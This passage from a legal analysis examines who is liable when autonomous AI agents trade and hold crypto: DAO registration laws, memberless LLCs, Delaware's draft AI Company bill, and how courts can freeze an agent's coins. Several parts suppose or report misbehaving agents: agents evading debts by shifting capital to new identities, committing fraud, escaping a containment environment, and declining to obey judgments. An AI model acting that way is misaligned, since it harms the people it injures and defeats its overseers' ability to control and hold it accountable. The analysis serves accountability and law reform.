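The rule would be of little use against an AI agent that runs alone, because a partnership and an unincorporated association each need at least two persons, and an AI agent is not a person. Orrick's ruling depended on there being a group to hold responsible.

If two friends launch a trading agent and split its profits, they are probably partners, and each could owe the full amount of a judgment against the business. If one person launches it and keeps the profits, there is no partnership, but there is also no company to shield that person from liability. Partnership law only adds to the people who can be made to pay. In both cases the claimant still has to prove that somebody did something wrong, such as releasing the agent carelessly.

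If the agent no longer has any ties to humans, no partners remain. Partners who leave are still liable for debts from their time in the business, but generally not for debts that arise long after they have gone. Two friends who left the business in 2026 would therefore not be liable as partners for a fraud the agent commits in 2030, though either could still be liable for launching the agent carelessly.

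However, an agent may involve more people than its deployer intended. If it sells tokens whose holders can vote on its budget or change its instructions, a court could treat the holders as partners, as Burns did. An agent might also buy voting tokens in somebody else's DAO. The agent couldn't become a partner, but a deployer who controlled its votes might.

### Four laws for registered DAOs

Registration makes the DAO a legal person separate from its members and gives them a liability shield, so they do not personally owe its debts. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions the laws of Wyoming and Utah as examples. Wyoming now has two such laws, and the Marshall Islands, which competes for company registrations, has its own.

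| Law | Must a human remain? | Who receives legal papers? | Who is shielded? | What ends the entity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC (2021) | It needs a member, but a company can be one | A registered agent in Wyoming | Members | A members' vote, an event written into the code, a year of inactivity, or a state order |
| Wyoming nonprofit DAO (2024) | It needs at least 100 members, who can include companies | An agent, if the DAO has appointed one | Members and administrators | Its own rules, a members' vote or a court order |
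| Utah (in force since 2024) | It has members, but they need not be human | A registered agent in Utah | Members, except those who vote against paying a judgment | Its own rules, a members' vote or loss of its registration |
| Marshall Islands (2022) | It needs a member, but a company can be one | A registered agent in the Marshall Islands | Members | Much the same events as in Wyoming's 2021 law |

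(A registered agent in this sense is a person or firm that accepts court papers for a company, and has nothing to do with AI.)

Wyoming's 2021 law created a special type of limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. The law originally let founders choose between management by the members and management by an algorithm. Since a 2022 amendment, it has given management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts. Software can still make the everyday decisions, but the members are legally in charge. The company has to tell the state which smart contracts it uses and must be able to update them, so it can't run on immutable code like the Tornado Cash pools.

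A Wyoming DAO LLC dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year. This works well for a DAO whose members have lost interest and whose software does nothing. But if an agent keeps trading unsupervised after everyone has left, the company is still taking actions, so the rule doesn't dissolve it.

Wyoming's 2024 law on decentralized unincorporated nonprofit associations (DUNAs) suits large communities that don't want to become companies. A DUNA can run a profitable business but has to use the profits for its common purpose. It can pay members reasonable amounts for their work but can't pay them dividends, so it would be a poor fit for an agent that exists to send its deployer a share of its earnings.

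The minimum of 100 members is the closest any of the four laws comes to requiring that people stay involved. Someone with a hundred wallets is still one member, but token holders are often anonymous, so a deployer posing as a hundred people might be hard to catch. Companies can also be members, and one person can form many of them. The law doesn't require members to pay attention either, so a hundred people who once received a free token and forgot about it could satisfy the minimum while the agent runs by itself.

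Utah requires a DAO to publish its code and its rules, and to give the public a way to contact it. If a DAO refuses to obey an enforceable judgment, the members who voted against paying become liable in proportion to their voting rights. On a judgment of $300,000, a member with 10% of the votes who voted against paying would owe $30,000. This rule makes sense when the treasury can pay only if members vote. It achieves nothing if the members have gone, because members become liable only by voting against payment.

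The Marshall Islands law resembles Wyoming's 2021 law, but it also requires members with a large share of the votes to prove who they are to the registry or its agents. A claimant might then be able to get their names through a court. Limited liability would still protect these members from the DAO's debts, so the names would help mainly if a member had personally done something wrong.

None of these laws lets an AI agent be a member, because a member has to be a person, and they don't ensure that a human is watching the agent.

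### Bayern's memberless LLC

Bayern, who teaches at Florida State University, proposed a way to do without members altogether. He introduced the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in an article the following year. It uses ordinary LLC law, which lets owners write almost any internal rules they like, and has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC by filing a short form with a state, and becomes its only member.
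2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the document that contains the company's internal rules. It requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The member transfers to the company whatever the software needs, such as a wallet, the rights to the code and a contract for servers.
4. The member withdraws.

A memberless LLC has no owners, and only its operating agreement governs it. Software that runs the company is still not a legal person, but if it rents a server, the company is the customer, and the company owns any money the software earns. Bayern claims that software can get most of the practical benefits of legal personality this way, without any legislature voting to grant it.

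The obvious objection to a memberless LLC is that it could exist only briefly, because LLC statutes are written for companies with members. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Other states set different periods or let the last member's representative continue the company.

Bayern replies that the 90-day rule is only a default. The uniform act lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and this rule is not on the list, so the agreement could say that the company continues without members. For states where the rule is mandatory, he suggests two companies. The founder forms company A, which forms company B and becomes its only member. The founder then makes B a member of A and withdraws. Each company is now the other's only member, so the 90 days never start to run, and the same software can control both.

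The reply seems correct as a reading of the list, but it is less certain that a judge would accept the result. The uniform act describes an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is odd for one to bind a company that has no members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), argues that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts would not let LLCs give AI systems legal personality in this way. The two-company version is harder to challenge on the wording, because a company can plainly be a member of an LLC, but a judge might still see it as an evasion. No court seems to have decided the question.

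Someone the agent has harmed might prefer Bayern to be wrong that the agreement can remove the 90-day rule. Before a dissolved LLC ceases to exist, it has to be wound up, which means collecting its property and paying its creditors. Under the uniform act, a court can appoint someone to do this if there are no members. The rule would thus put a human in charge of the agent's money three months after the deployer left. If Bayern is right, a deployer can use the agreement to remove this safeguard.

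Even a valid memberless LLC would be better for a claimant than an agent with no company, because the LLC would own the coins and the claimant could get a judgment against it. But the claimant would have no current owners to pursue. Courts sometimes ignore a company's liability shield when its owners have abused it, for example by draining the company's money for their own use. With a memberless LLC, the claimant would have to persuade a judge to hold a former member liable, and that person may have left years before the loss.

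### Should software be able to control a company?

Bayern's idea alarmed Lynn LoPucki, an American scholar of business law. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepted that software could control a company and argued that this made AI considerably more dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial business, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. An algorithm cannot be imprisoned or lose its nerve. It can also hide behind the company's identity, since customers and banks may not realise that no human is running the company.

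LoPucki doubted that governments could stop algorithms from controlling companies, for four reasons. Algorithms can already control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. A company can move to another legal system quickly and cheaply. Governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. And because states and countries compete for registration fees, any government that bans algorithmic control can expect to lose business to one that allows it.

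The point about ownership records has held up well. In 2021 Congress passed a law that would have made most small US companies report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The prediction about crime is more doubtful. A criminal agent can already take payment in cryptocurrency without forming a company, and registering one leaves a record that investigators can follow. A company would help it mainly with things that still require a legal identity, such as opening a bank account, leasing an office or hiring staff, and in those dealings somebody might ask to meet a human.

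In a 2023 essay in *Science*, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay agreed that US company law may already let an AI system run an LLC without a human in charge, but thought the law should prepare for this and not just try to prevent it. Nay later summarised the argument in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), saying that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents such a company.

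That article also argues that a ban would probably fail, and that the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. It argues for giving the agent a legal identity instead, which would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Nay has a commercial interest because his company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the AIC, Delaware's proposed company run by an AI agent. His co-author is Delaware's Secretary of State.

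LoPucki and Nay agree about what the law allows but disagree about whom a legal identity would help. LoPucki worries that it would help an AI agent pass as a normal business, while Nay thinks it would help people who need to sue the agent. Both effects seem real, and which is larger depends on the conditions attached to the identity. An LLC with no named controller and no money set aside protects the deployer from liability but gives the public very little in return.

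### What a victim gains from registration

The clearest benefit of registering a DAO as an LLC is that claimants have a named defendant and an address for service. The CFTC had to serve Ooki DAO through a chat box and then persuade a judge that this was sufficient. Someone suing a Wyoming DAO LLC can serve its registered agent. If the agent has resigned because nobody paid its fee, states generally provide another way to serve the company, often through a public official. The claimant can then get a judgment even if no human appears to defend the case.

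Registration also settles who owns the agent's money, provided the deployer has transferred the wallet to the registered entity. The entity still owns the coins after the deployer dies, and an official who winds up the entity has a clear right to them but may not have the key needed to move them.

A registered name is useful only as long as the agent and its money stay attached to it. In *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its abilities and capital but drops the identity that carries its debts. They compare this with shell companies that cannot pay. Suppose an agent's company owes $300,000 and holds $400,000. The agent could send the money to a new wallet, start working through a second company and leave the first with nothing. To reverse the transfer, the victim would have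 to find the new company and then the key to the new wallet. Chaffer and colleagues would give each agent a permanent, non-transferable digital identity, so that its history follows it across platforms. That would help honest businesses avoid an agent with unpaid debts, but only if they checked and the agent could not start again under a new identity.

The larger gap is that neither the four DAO laws nor ordinary LLC law requires an entity to hold a minimum sum or buy insurance. A deployer can register a company for a few hundred dollars, leave it with almost no assets and let its agent deal with the public. Someone who wins a judgment against the company can collect only what it holds.

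Registration leaves some victims worse off. The users who lost money in the bZx hack could sue investment firms as partners because the DAO had never registered. If its founders had formed a Wyoming DAO LLC, those firms would have been members with limited liability, and the users could normally have claimed only against the DAO's treasury.

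## Delaware's proposed company run by an AI agent

Under the DAO laws, a deployer can register a company for an agent without setting aside any money for the people the agent might harm. In June 2026 a Delaware state committee proposed a draft bill that would require some money to be set aside. The bill would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. The company's single owner, called the member, would have to keep it funded.

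The idea grew out of a programme for testing AI that the state announced in July 2025 (Delaware Department of State, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). State Representative Krista Griffith, who chairs Delaware's AI commission, told its members that the state wanted to start with corporate governance because so many corporations have their legal home there, Government Technology reported.

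The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and is not yet law. Representative Cyndie Romer told the news site Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. On 19 November, Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported that nobody had introduced it, and linked to the June text. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs approval from three-fifths of all members of each house.

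### The test programme

At first, AICs could exist only in a supervised test, which the draft calls a regulatory sandbox. A committee with ten voting members would decide who takes part. The members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI commission. The governor would choose four of the other six, and the Secretary of State would choose the remaining two.

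A company would apply separately for each use of an agent it wanted to test, and would have 24 months to finish each test. It could ask for exemptions from particular Delaware rules, but the agency in charge of a rule could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full. The programme would run for 30 months, and the act would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

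Only organisations formed under Delaware law can apply, although another part of the draft lets an individual own an AIC. During the test, a person who wanted to own one would first have to form an ordinary Delaware company and make that company the member.

The draft also seems to keep AICs from doing business with consumers. It allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and it defines "entity" to exclude individuals. The drafters may not have intended this, since their committee chair has talked about protecting ordinary Delawareans who deal with AI agents. The restriction doesn't protect bystanders, because an agent can break into a stranger's server without doing business with anyone.

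Before dealing with a customer, an AIC would have to disclose the name and contact details of the company behind it, the liability shield, and the date the test will end. The customer would therefore know whom to sue, unlike the investors who bought scam tokens on Uniswap. By going ahead with the deal, the customer would also accept that only Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, can hear a dispute about it.

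Quinn points to a transparency problem in the draft, which would keep many of the records that companies give the state outside Delaware's freedom of information law. A claimant could still ask a court to make the company produce its own copies. But the company would only have to keep them for two years after it leaves the programme, and some claimants would have three years from the announcement of an AIC's dissolution to sue, so the records could be gone before they do.

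### The agent as manager

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". As manager, the agent would run the AIC's business, with authority to act for the company, and would have to document every action in a signed record. The member could retrain or replace it. If the AIC had no agent, the member would have to appoint a new one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

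An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. A reporter from Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he didn't believe any company would do that.

The most useful part for claimants may be a short section on knowledge and intent. Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or meant, which is hard to establish when software did the harm. The draft deals with this by presumption:

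- The agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains, or can derive from its structure, abilities and training.
- The agent intended any act it took or directed someone else to take.
- The agent also intended the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

Suppose an agent sells a used machine and tells the buyer it works, although a repair report in the agent's files shows that it doesn't. A buyer who alleges fraud normally has to show that somebody knew the statement was false. Here the buyer would not have to find a human who lied, because the buyer could rely on the presumptions that the agent and the AIC knew what was in the report and that the agent meant the buyer to pay for a broken machine.

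The presumption about knowledge is broad because a language model trained on much of the internet can derive a vast number of facts, including many it never considered when it acted. A court would presumably let the AIC produce evidence against the presumption, but the draft doesn't explain how. The presumption about consequences is narrower, covering only what a prudent person could have foreseen, so it wouldn't help a claimant with unforeseeable harm, which negligence law also leaves out. Neither presumption applies to the member, so the claimant would still have to prove what the member knew.

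### The member's shield

The member of an AIC has the usual liability shield, and the draft would add to it. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it did the harm, a claimant could not argue that the member should pay because the AIC was just the member's instrument or acted as the member's legal agent.

The member loses the protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. Under the draft, a violation is wilful even if the person did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

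The draft also allows members to be held liable under other laws for their own conduct. The shield protects a member only as an owner of the company, so a member that carelessly released a dangerous agent could still face a negligence claim.

If the AIC had too little capital, the member doesn't automatically owe its debts. The claimant can then argue that the AIC was the member's instrument, but has to establish this under ordinary law. The draft gives creditors a more direct remedy by letting them make the member put in the missing capital.

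### How much money an AIC needs

An AIC has to pass five tests to count as adequately capitalised. It must be able to continue as a going concern, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. The other two tests use a "minimum capital amount", which the Secretary of State would set. The draft gives no figure for it. One compares the AIC's assets with what it owes:

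total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital amount

Liabilities here include contingent ones, which are debts the company may turn out to owe, such as damages from a lawsuit it could lose. The table assumes a minimum capital amount of $500,000 and counts each claim at its full value.

| | No new claim | New claim of $300,000 | New claim of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
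| Total liabilities | $1.3 million | $1.6 million | $6.3 million |
| Assets must exceed | $1.8 million | $2.1 million | $6.8 million |
| Member must add | Nothing | More than $100,000 | More than $4.8 million |

The draft doesn't specify how the company should value a contingent claim, and the method can determine whether it needs new money to pass. If the company thinks it has an even chance of losing the $300,000 lawsuit and records half that amount, its assets have to exceed only $1.95 million, and it passes without any new money.

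The remaining test requires the AIC to have cash and cash equivalents at least equal to the minimum capital amount. If the company in the table had $200,000 in the bank and the rest of its $2 million in equipment, it would pass the asset test before the new claim but fail the cash test, and would need another $300,000 in cash.

Cryptocurrency would probably not count towards the cash test. The draft's list covers money, unrestricted bank balances and very short-term securities, which excludes ether and probably stablecoins. This exclusion could matter a lot to an injured person. In the earlier example, an agent causes a $300,000 loss and holds $400,000 in a wallet that nobody else can open. If an AIC owned the wallet and also had $500,000 in a bank account, the victim could collect the full $300,000 from the bank, provided that other creditors had not already taken the money.

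However, the draft doesn't prevent the agent, which manages the company, from spending the cash on servers. The AIC would then fail the test and the member would have to add money, but somebody would first have to notice the shortfall. The committee could demand periodic reports, though the draft doesn't set a schedule for them.

### Can creditors make the member pay?

The member must put in enough cash at the start, and must add more whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised. If the member doesn't, a creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. The AIC can't pay profits to the member if doing so would leave it short of capital, and a member that knowingly takes such a payment must return the excess.

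If the duty to add money is read literally, it nearly cancels the liability shield. After the $5 million claim in the table, the member isn't liable for the AIC's debts but has to give the AIC more than $4.8 million, which the AIC will use to pay those debts. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield works "like any limited liability company". A judge would have to reconcile the two rules, perhaps by limiting the duty to the claims an AIC could expect in the ordinary course of its business.

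A member might also escape by dissolving the AIC, which it can do at any time. For claims that creditors bring after dissolution, the draft limits the member's total liability to what the member received from the company after dissolution. It is unclear whether a duty to add money would survive if it arose before the dissolution.

Even if the creditor wins, the member may not have the money to pay. In the test programme the member is always an organisation, usually one with limited liability. Applicants have to prove that they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but the continuing duty to be adequately capitalised covers only the AIC. If the member has emptied its bank account a year later, the creditor can't collect anything unless it has grounds to sue the people behind the member. Liability insurance would help, but the draft doesn't require it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*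 describes the AIC as arguably a whole new challenge for the insurers who cover directors and officers.

### What happens when the member disappears

An AIC can't continue without an owner, unlike Shawn Bayern's memberless LLC, which is supposed to. A member automatically stops being one if it dies, dissolves, goes bankrupt or loses the legal capacity to act. The AIC then has no member, so it dissolves with no grace period. One AIC can't be the member of another, so two AICs can't own each other.

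Suppose a software company tests an agent through an AIC and then goes bankrupt. Its membership ends and the AIC dissolves, but continues to exist while someone winds it up. That person pays the AIC's creditors first, then hands over anything left for the benefit of the software company's creditors. If the AIC was short of capital, its creditors can also claim the missing money in the software company's bankruptcy, because under the draft the member still owes it even when it can't pay. They might recover only a small part of it. The bankruptcy official might also dispute that the membership ended, since federal bankruptcy law overrides some rules that take away a person's property because of bankruptcy.

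The draft's weak point is that there may be nobody to wind up the company. It allows a legal representative of the last member to do so but doesn't require it. The Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, an independent person who takes charge of the assets, but only for cause and presumably only if somebody asks.

During the test, a human owner's death would take longer to affect the AIC, because the AIC's member is a company. If one person owned that company, it would at first survive the owner's death and remain the AIC's member. Under Delaware's ordinary LLC law, the owner's representative normally has 90 days to keep the company going with a new member. Otherwise, the company dissolves, and the AIC dissolves with it.

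An AIC continues if its member stops paying attention, because the member hasn't died, dissolved or gone bankrupt. Creditors, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC for cause, such as a lack of capital. The official who runs the programme could also act without a court, by suspending the test and ordering the AIC to dissolve. The test also has an end date, so the state would have a reason to look into an abandoned AIC within about two years. That safeguard wouldn't apply to an AIC that Delaware allowed to continue permanently. If nobody paid its annual tax of $1,000 for three years, the state would cancel its registration, even if the agent was still running and nobody had collected the money.

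### If the agent keeps acting or keeps the keys

Dissolving a company doesn't switch off its software. Applicants therefore have to swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent when the test ends, or earlier if the state suspends it. They also have to describe the emergency measures they could use to stop unauthorised activity. These requirements improve on the DAO laws, none of which has an equivalent. But applicants don't have to show that the measures work, and even tested measures can fail. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 from an environment that it had tested and that was meant to contain them. The promise also comes from the member, so it may be worth little if the member's engineers have left and its offices have closed.

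If the agent kept trading after the AIC dissolved, its customers might not know about the dissolution, because the AIC has to file a certificate only at the end of its winding up. The draft also doesn't specify when the agent loses its authority to make contracts. People who suffer losses during the winding up can claim against any assets the AIC hasn't yet distributed. Once the certificate is filed, the company no longer exists, and an agent that is still running has no owner. The draft has no procedure for reviving the company to deal with money the agent earns later.

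The draft doesn't mention private keys. Whoever winds up an AIC has to "marshal" its assets, and a receiver would have a clear right to the coins in its wallet, but couldn't move them without the key. The duty to be able to terminate the agent could make this worse, because a member that deletes an agent with the only copy of the key also puts the coins out of creditors' reach.

The state could fix this without changing the bill. The committee can attach conditions when it approves an application, so it could require the member or a trust company to hold a usable copy of every key. It could also ask for a demonstration that the shutdown procedure leaves the money accessible.

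### The case for the draft

The bill's supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and the law must adapt. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the draft, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that no one was clearly accountable when things went wrong. According to Spotlight Delaware, he saw this mainly as a problem for the people on the other side of the transactions, since technology companies would operate regardless.

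In July, John Nay of Norm Ai and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argued in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that a legal identity gives injured people an entity to sue. They also emphasise the limits on the experiment. The liability shield exists only inside the programme and only for companies that follow its rules, customers know what they are dealing with, and officials can shut a company down. They compare the AIC with the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation, which were also controversial at first. They aim to "pilot agentic commerce in daylight" and give legislators a record to work from.

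Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run the programme (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). Like Nay's firm, Delaware has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted on X that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the Delaware programme.

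A claimant would rather sue an AIC with $500,000 in the bank than an anonymous wallet. But the deployers who cause the worst problems are unlikely to apply, because an applicant has to name its key staff, disclose their criminal convictions and open its records to the state. The programme would mostly attract companies that claimants could already find, and it would give those companies a liability shield in return. Its benefit to the public therefore depends on whether the capital rules are worth more to victims than the claims the shield removes.

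### The objections

Critics disagree about whether the shield would work. John Jenkins, who writes for a website for corporate lawyers, reports in *Alternative Entities* (2026) that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would give owners the protection they expect. Several features of the draft could support that doubt. The member can still be liable for its own carelessness and might have to add money without any clear limit. The extra protection also depends on whether the AIC had enough capital when it did the harm, so claimants would have a strong reason to dispute its accounts. They might argue that an act causing $5 million of damage immediately creates a $5 million liability, which leaves the AIC short of capital at that moment.

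The member might not be protected in other states' courts either. Under the draft, Delaware law governs the member's liability for the AIC's debts, and courts elsewhere usually accept such a rule. But a Californian whose records the agent destroyed could sue the member for its own negligence, and under California's AB 316 the member couldn't argue in its defense that the AI had acted autonomously.

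Jenkins has the opposite worry. He asks why anyone would want a legal entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, made a more moderate version of this criticism to the Financial Times, saying that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters hadn't justified it well enough. This is a fair complaint about the published case for the bill. The supporters explain at length why an agent should have a legal identity, but an AIC could have one without its owner getting extra protection. Zeberkiewicz's explanation is that the shield is the incentive to join, which is a reason for companies to want it and only indirectly a reason for the public to grant it. (Whether liability shields make owners less careful is a separate dispute.)

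The most powerful critic so far is James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer wrote to Governor Meyer on 26 October asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He was concerned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions, and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said only that it was reviewing the letter.

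Comer may not be able to take this much further. His party lost the House in November, and the committee's incoming chair is the Democrat Robert Garcia (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). Garcia's first announced investigations concern President Trump's family and allies.

### Should an AI be a legal person?

The AIC would be a legal person, like any company, but the agent would not. The draft extends the word "person" to include an AI agent only where the word refers to a company's manager.

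The European Parliament considered going further in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with harm by robots, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Another option was to eventually make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, partly because they feared that manufacturers would use it to avoid responsibility.

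The European Commission never proposed legal personality for autonomous systems. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that it was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could be held liable for the harm. The group also pointed out that suing an electronic person would be useless unless it had money, and that setting aside a fixed fund would in effect cap what victims could collect, so they would try to sue the people behind it anyway. In 2020 the European Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

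The expert group's objection also applies to the AIC. Delaware's drafters have answered the first half by requiring capital and making the member replenish it. The second half still applies, because a victim whose loss exceeds the AIC's assets will try to recover the rest from the member, and much of the draft concerns when that should be possible.

A 2022 Idaho law denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes plants, the weather and bodies of water. These laws seem to have more to do with the campaign to give rivers and forests legal rights than with compensation for accidents. They probably wouldn't stop an AIC from doing business in either state, since the legal person would be a Delaware company and not the AI.

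In 2025, Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill in Ohio that was closer to a direct challenge to Delaware's proposal. Besides denying AI systems personhood, it would bar them from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, the job Delaware would give them. If one state banned AI managers while another licensed them, courts would have to decide whether an AIC's owner kept the liability shield after the agent caused harm in the state with the ban.

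Arbel and co-authors (2026) go beyond Delaware's proposal in an academic proposal for an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The company would hold the resources that the AIs need to achieve their goals. Like the AIC, it would tie an agent's actions to a human owner. It is also meant to address the difficulty of deciding what counts as a single AI when a program can run as thousands of copies. Arbel and co-authors expect AIs that control an A-corp to share control only with others that have the same goals, because they would otherwise risk losing its resources. Over time, they expect the company to become a stable entity with coherent aims that responds rationally to the threat of paying damages.

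Delaware's approach relies instead on the member, who can retrain or replace the agent at any time and whose money is at risk when the agent does damage. The A-corp could in theory still work after its human owner lost interest, as long as the AIs wanted to keep the company's assets. An AIC doesn't have that second safeguard, so the draft dissolves the company when the member is gone.

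## Can a court reach assets when only the agent holds the keys?

A court can declare that an agent's coins belong to a victim, a trustee or the state, but only a transfer signed with the private key can move them. In March 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, reported on what it means to control a digital asset. According to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) report on control of digital assets* (2026), the group compared having a private key to possessing a physical object, because the holder can move the asset whatever a court decides.

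A judge can punish a human who refuses to use a key, but not an AI agent. If only the agent has the key, the claimant has to find someone else a court can order to help, such as the company that issued the coins, an exchange, or the business that runs the agent's server.

### Stablecoin issuers

Most large stablecoins have a company behind them that promises to redeem each coin for a dollar. The smart contract that records who holds the coins can let the company block an address. The coins stay at the blocked address, but the contract rejects any attempt to send them, even with the right private key. The company can also destroy the blocked coins and issue the same amount to somebody else, so a victim can collect without the agent's key.

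Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, has frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, including over $2.1 billion connected to US law enforcement, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). In 2025 alone, it blocked 4,163 addresses holding about $1.26 billion, according to a count by the security firm BlockSec reported in Unlock Blockchain (2026). Tether later destroyed about $698 million of those coins and unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses. These figures don't show how much money was returned to victims.

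Police can often get USDT frozen before anyone has gone to court. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* lists police requests as one of the main reasons for freezes, along with sanctions and Tether's own analysis of suspicious payments. A victim might therefore get a faster result by going to the police than by starting with a lawsuit, if the police are willing to act.

Under the US Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), an approved company may issue stablecoins for payments only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and will comply. Such an order can require the company to seize, freeze or destroy coins it has issued, or to prevent their transfer. Exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin to Americans unless that company can and will obey such orders too. The Treasury is working out the details and is considering whether trading platforms should check that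 a coin's smart contract has the necessary functions, according to O'Donoghue's *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*.

The definition of a lawful order is narrow. The order has to be final, identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, and come from a court or agency acting "under Federal law". A federal forfeiture order would clearly qualify. A temporary freeze at the start of a lawsuit might not, because it isn't final. A California state court's order to enforce a negligence award might not, because it rests on state law. But a state court can also use its ordinary powers over a company within its jurisdiction, and because of the act, the company can't claim that it has no way to freeze the coins.

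Bitcoin and ether are native coins, meaning they are part of the blockchain itself and have no issuer, so nobody can block an address that holds them or replace the coins. An agent that expects a freeze could swap its stablecoin for bitcoin or ether, and a claimant would then have nobody to ask for one.

### Exchanges

An exchange that holds coins for its customers normally has the keys. A court can order it to freeze an account, identify the customer and hand over the coins, and this works well if the exchange cooperates.

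*Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited* (High Court, 2024) concerned stolen cryptocurrency, worth hundreds of millions, in a wallet that Oazo controlled. Oazo agreed to return it. The thieves had ignored lawsuits in New York and London, and Judge Mark Pelling gave them three more days to object before the transfer could go ahead. The victim had been trying to recover the money for about 17 months.

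In December 2025 a caller using the name Brian Smith offered to help Stephen Wilden, a German engineering executive, recover some bitcoin he had lost years earlier, then persuaded him to send about 32 more, worth nearly €2.6 million. Investigators traced all of it to the exchange HTX. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company believed to own HTX to disclose what it knew about the account. The company did not comply, and emailed back that Wilden should contact the police. In *Wilden v Person Unknown* (2026), High Court Deputy Judge Guy Vassall-Adams accused HTX of providing "a safe haven for the proceeds of crime". But a judge in London can do little to a foreign company that hides its owners.

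Exchanges are useful to a claimant only if the agent uses one. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and pays for its servers in cryptocurrency may never need an exchange. It can also swap coins on Uniswap, where no company takes custody of them.

### Server hosts and model providers

The company that hosts an agent can't sign a transfer, but it may be able to find the key. If the agent keeps its key in an ordinary file, the host can copy the disk and give the copy to the court. That won't work if the key is inside a trusted execution environment. In either case the claimant should ask the host to preserve the machine, since it may hold the only copy of the key.

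A company that supplies the agent's language model can cut off access and hand over records of what the agent was doing. Because an agent acts on its model's output, a provider under a court order could in principle also return an output that leads the agent to send its coins to an address the court controls. This could work even if the key is in sealed hardware, as long as the model runs outside that hardware, as TEE_HEE's did.

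Providers would probably resist such an order. In 2016 a US judge told Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, and the dispute ended without a final ruling when the FBI got into the phone another way. Secretly altering an answer would also make customers wonder whether to trust the provider. The method fails if the agent runs its own copy of an open model, or if the sealed program allows payments only to approved addresses.

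A claimant could ask the agent to pay. A developer might train its models to obey court orders, and an agent built on one of them might transfer the money when it received the judgment. This would cost far less than any other solution, but nobody could force the agent to comply, and an agent that has just defrauded someone probably wouldn't do so voluntarily.

### Orders against people nobody can name

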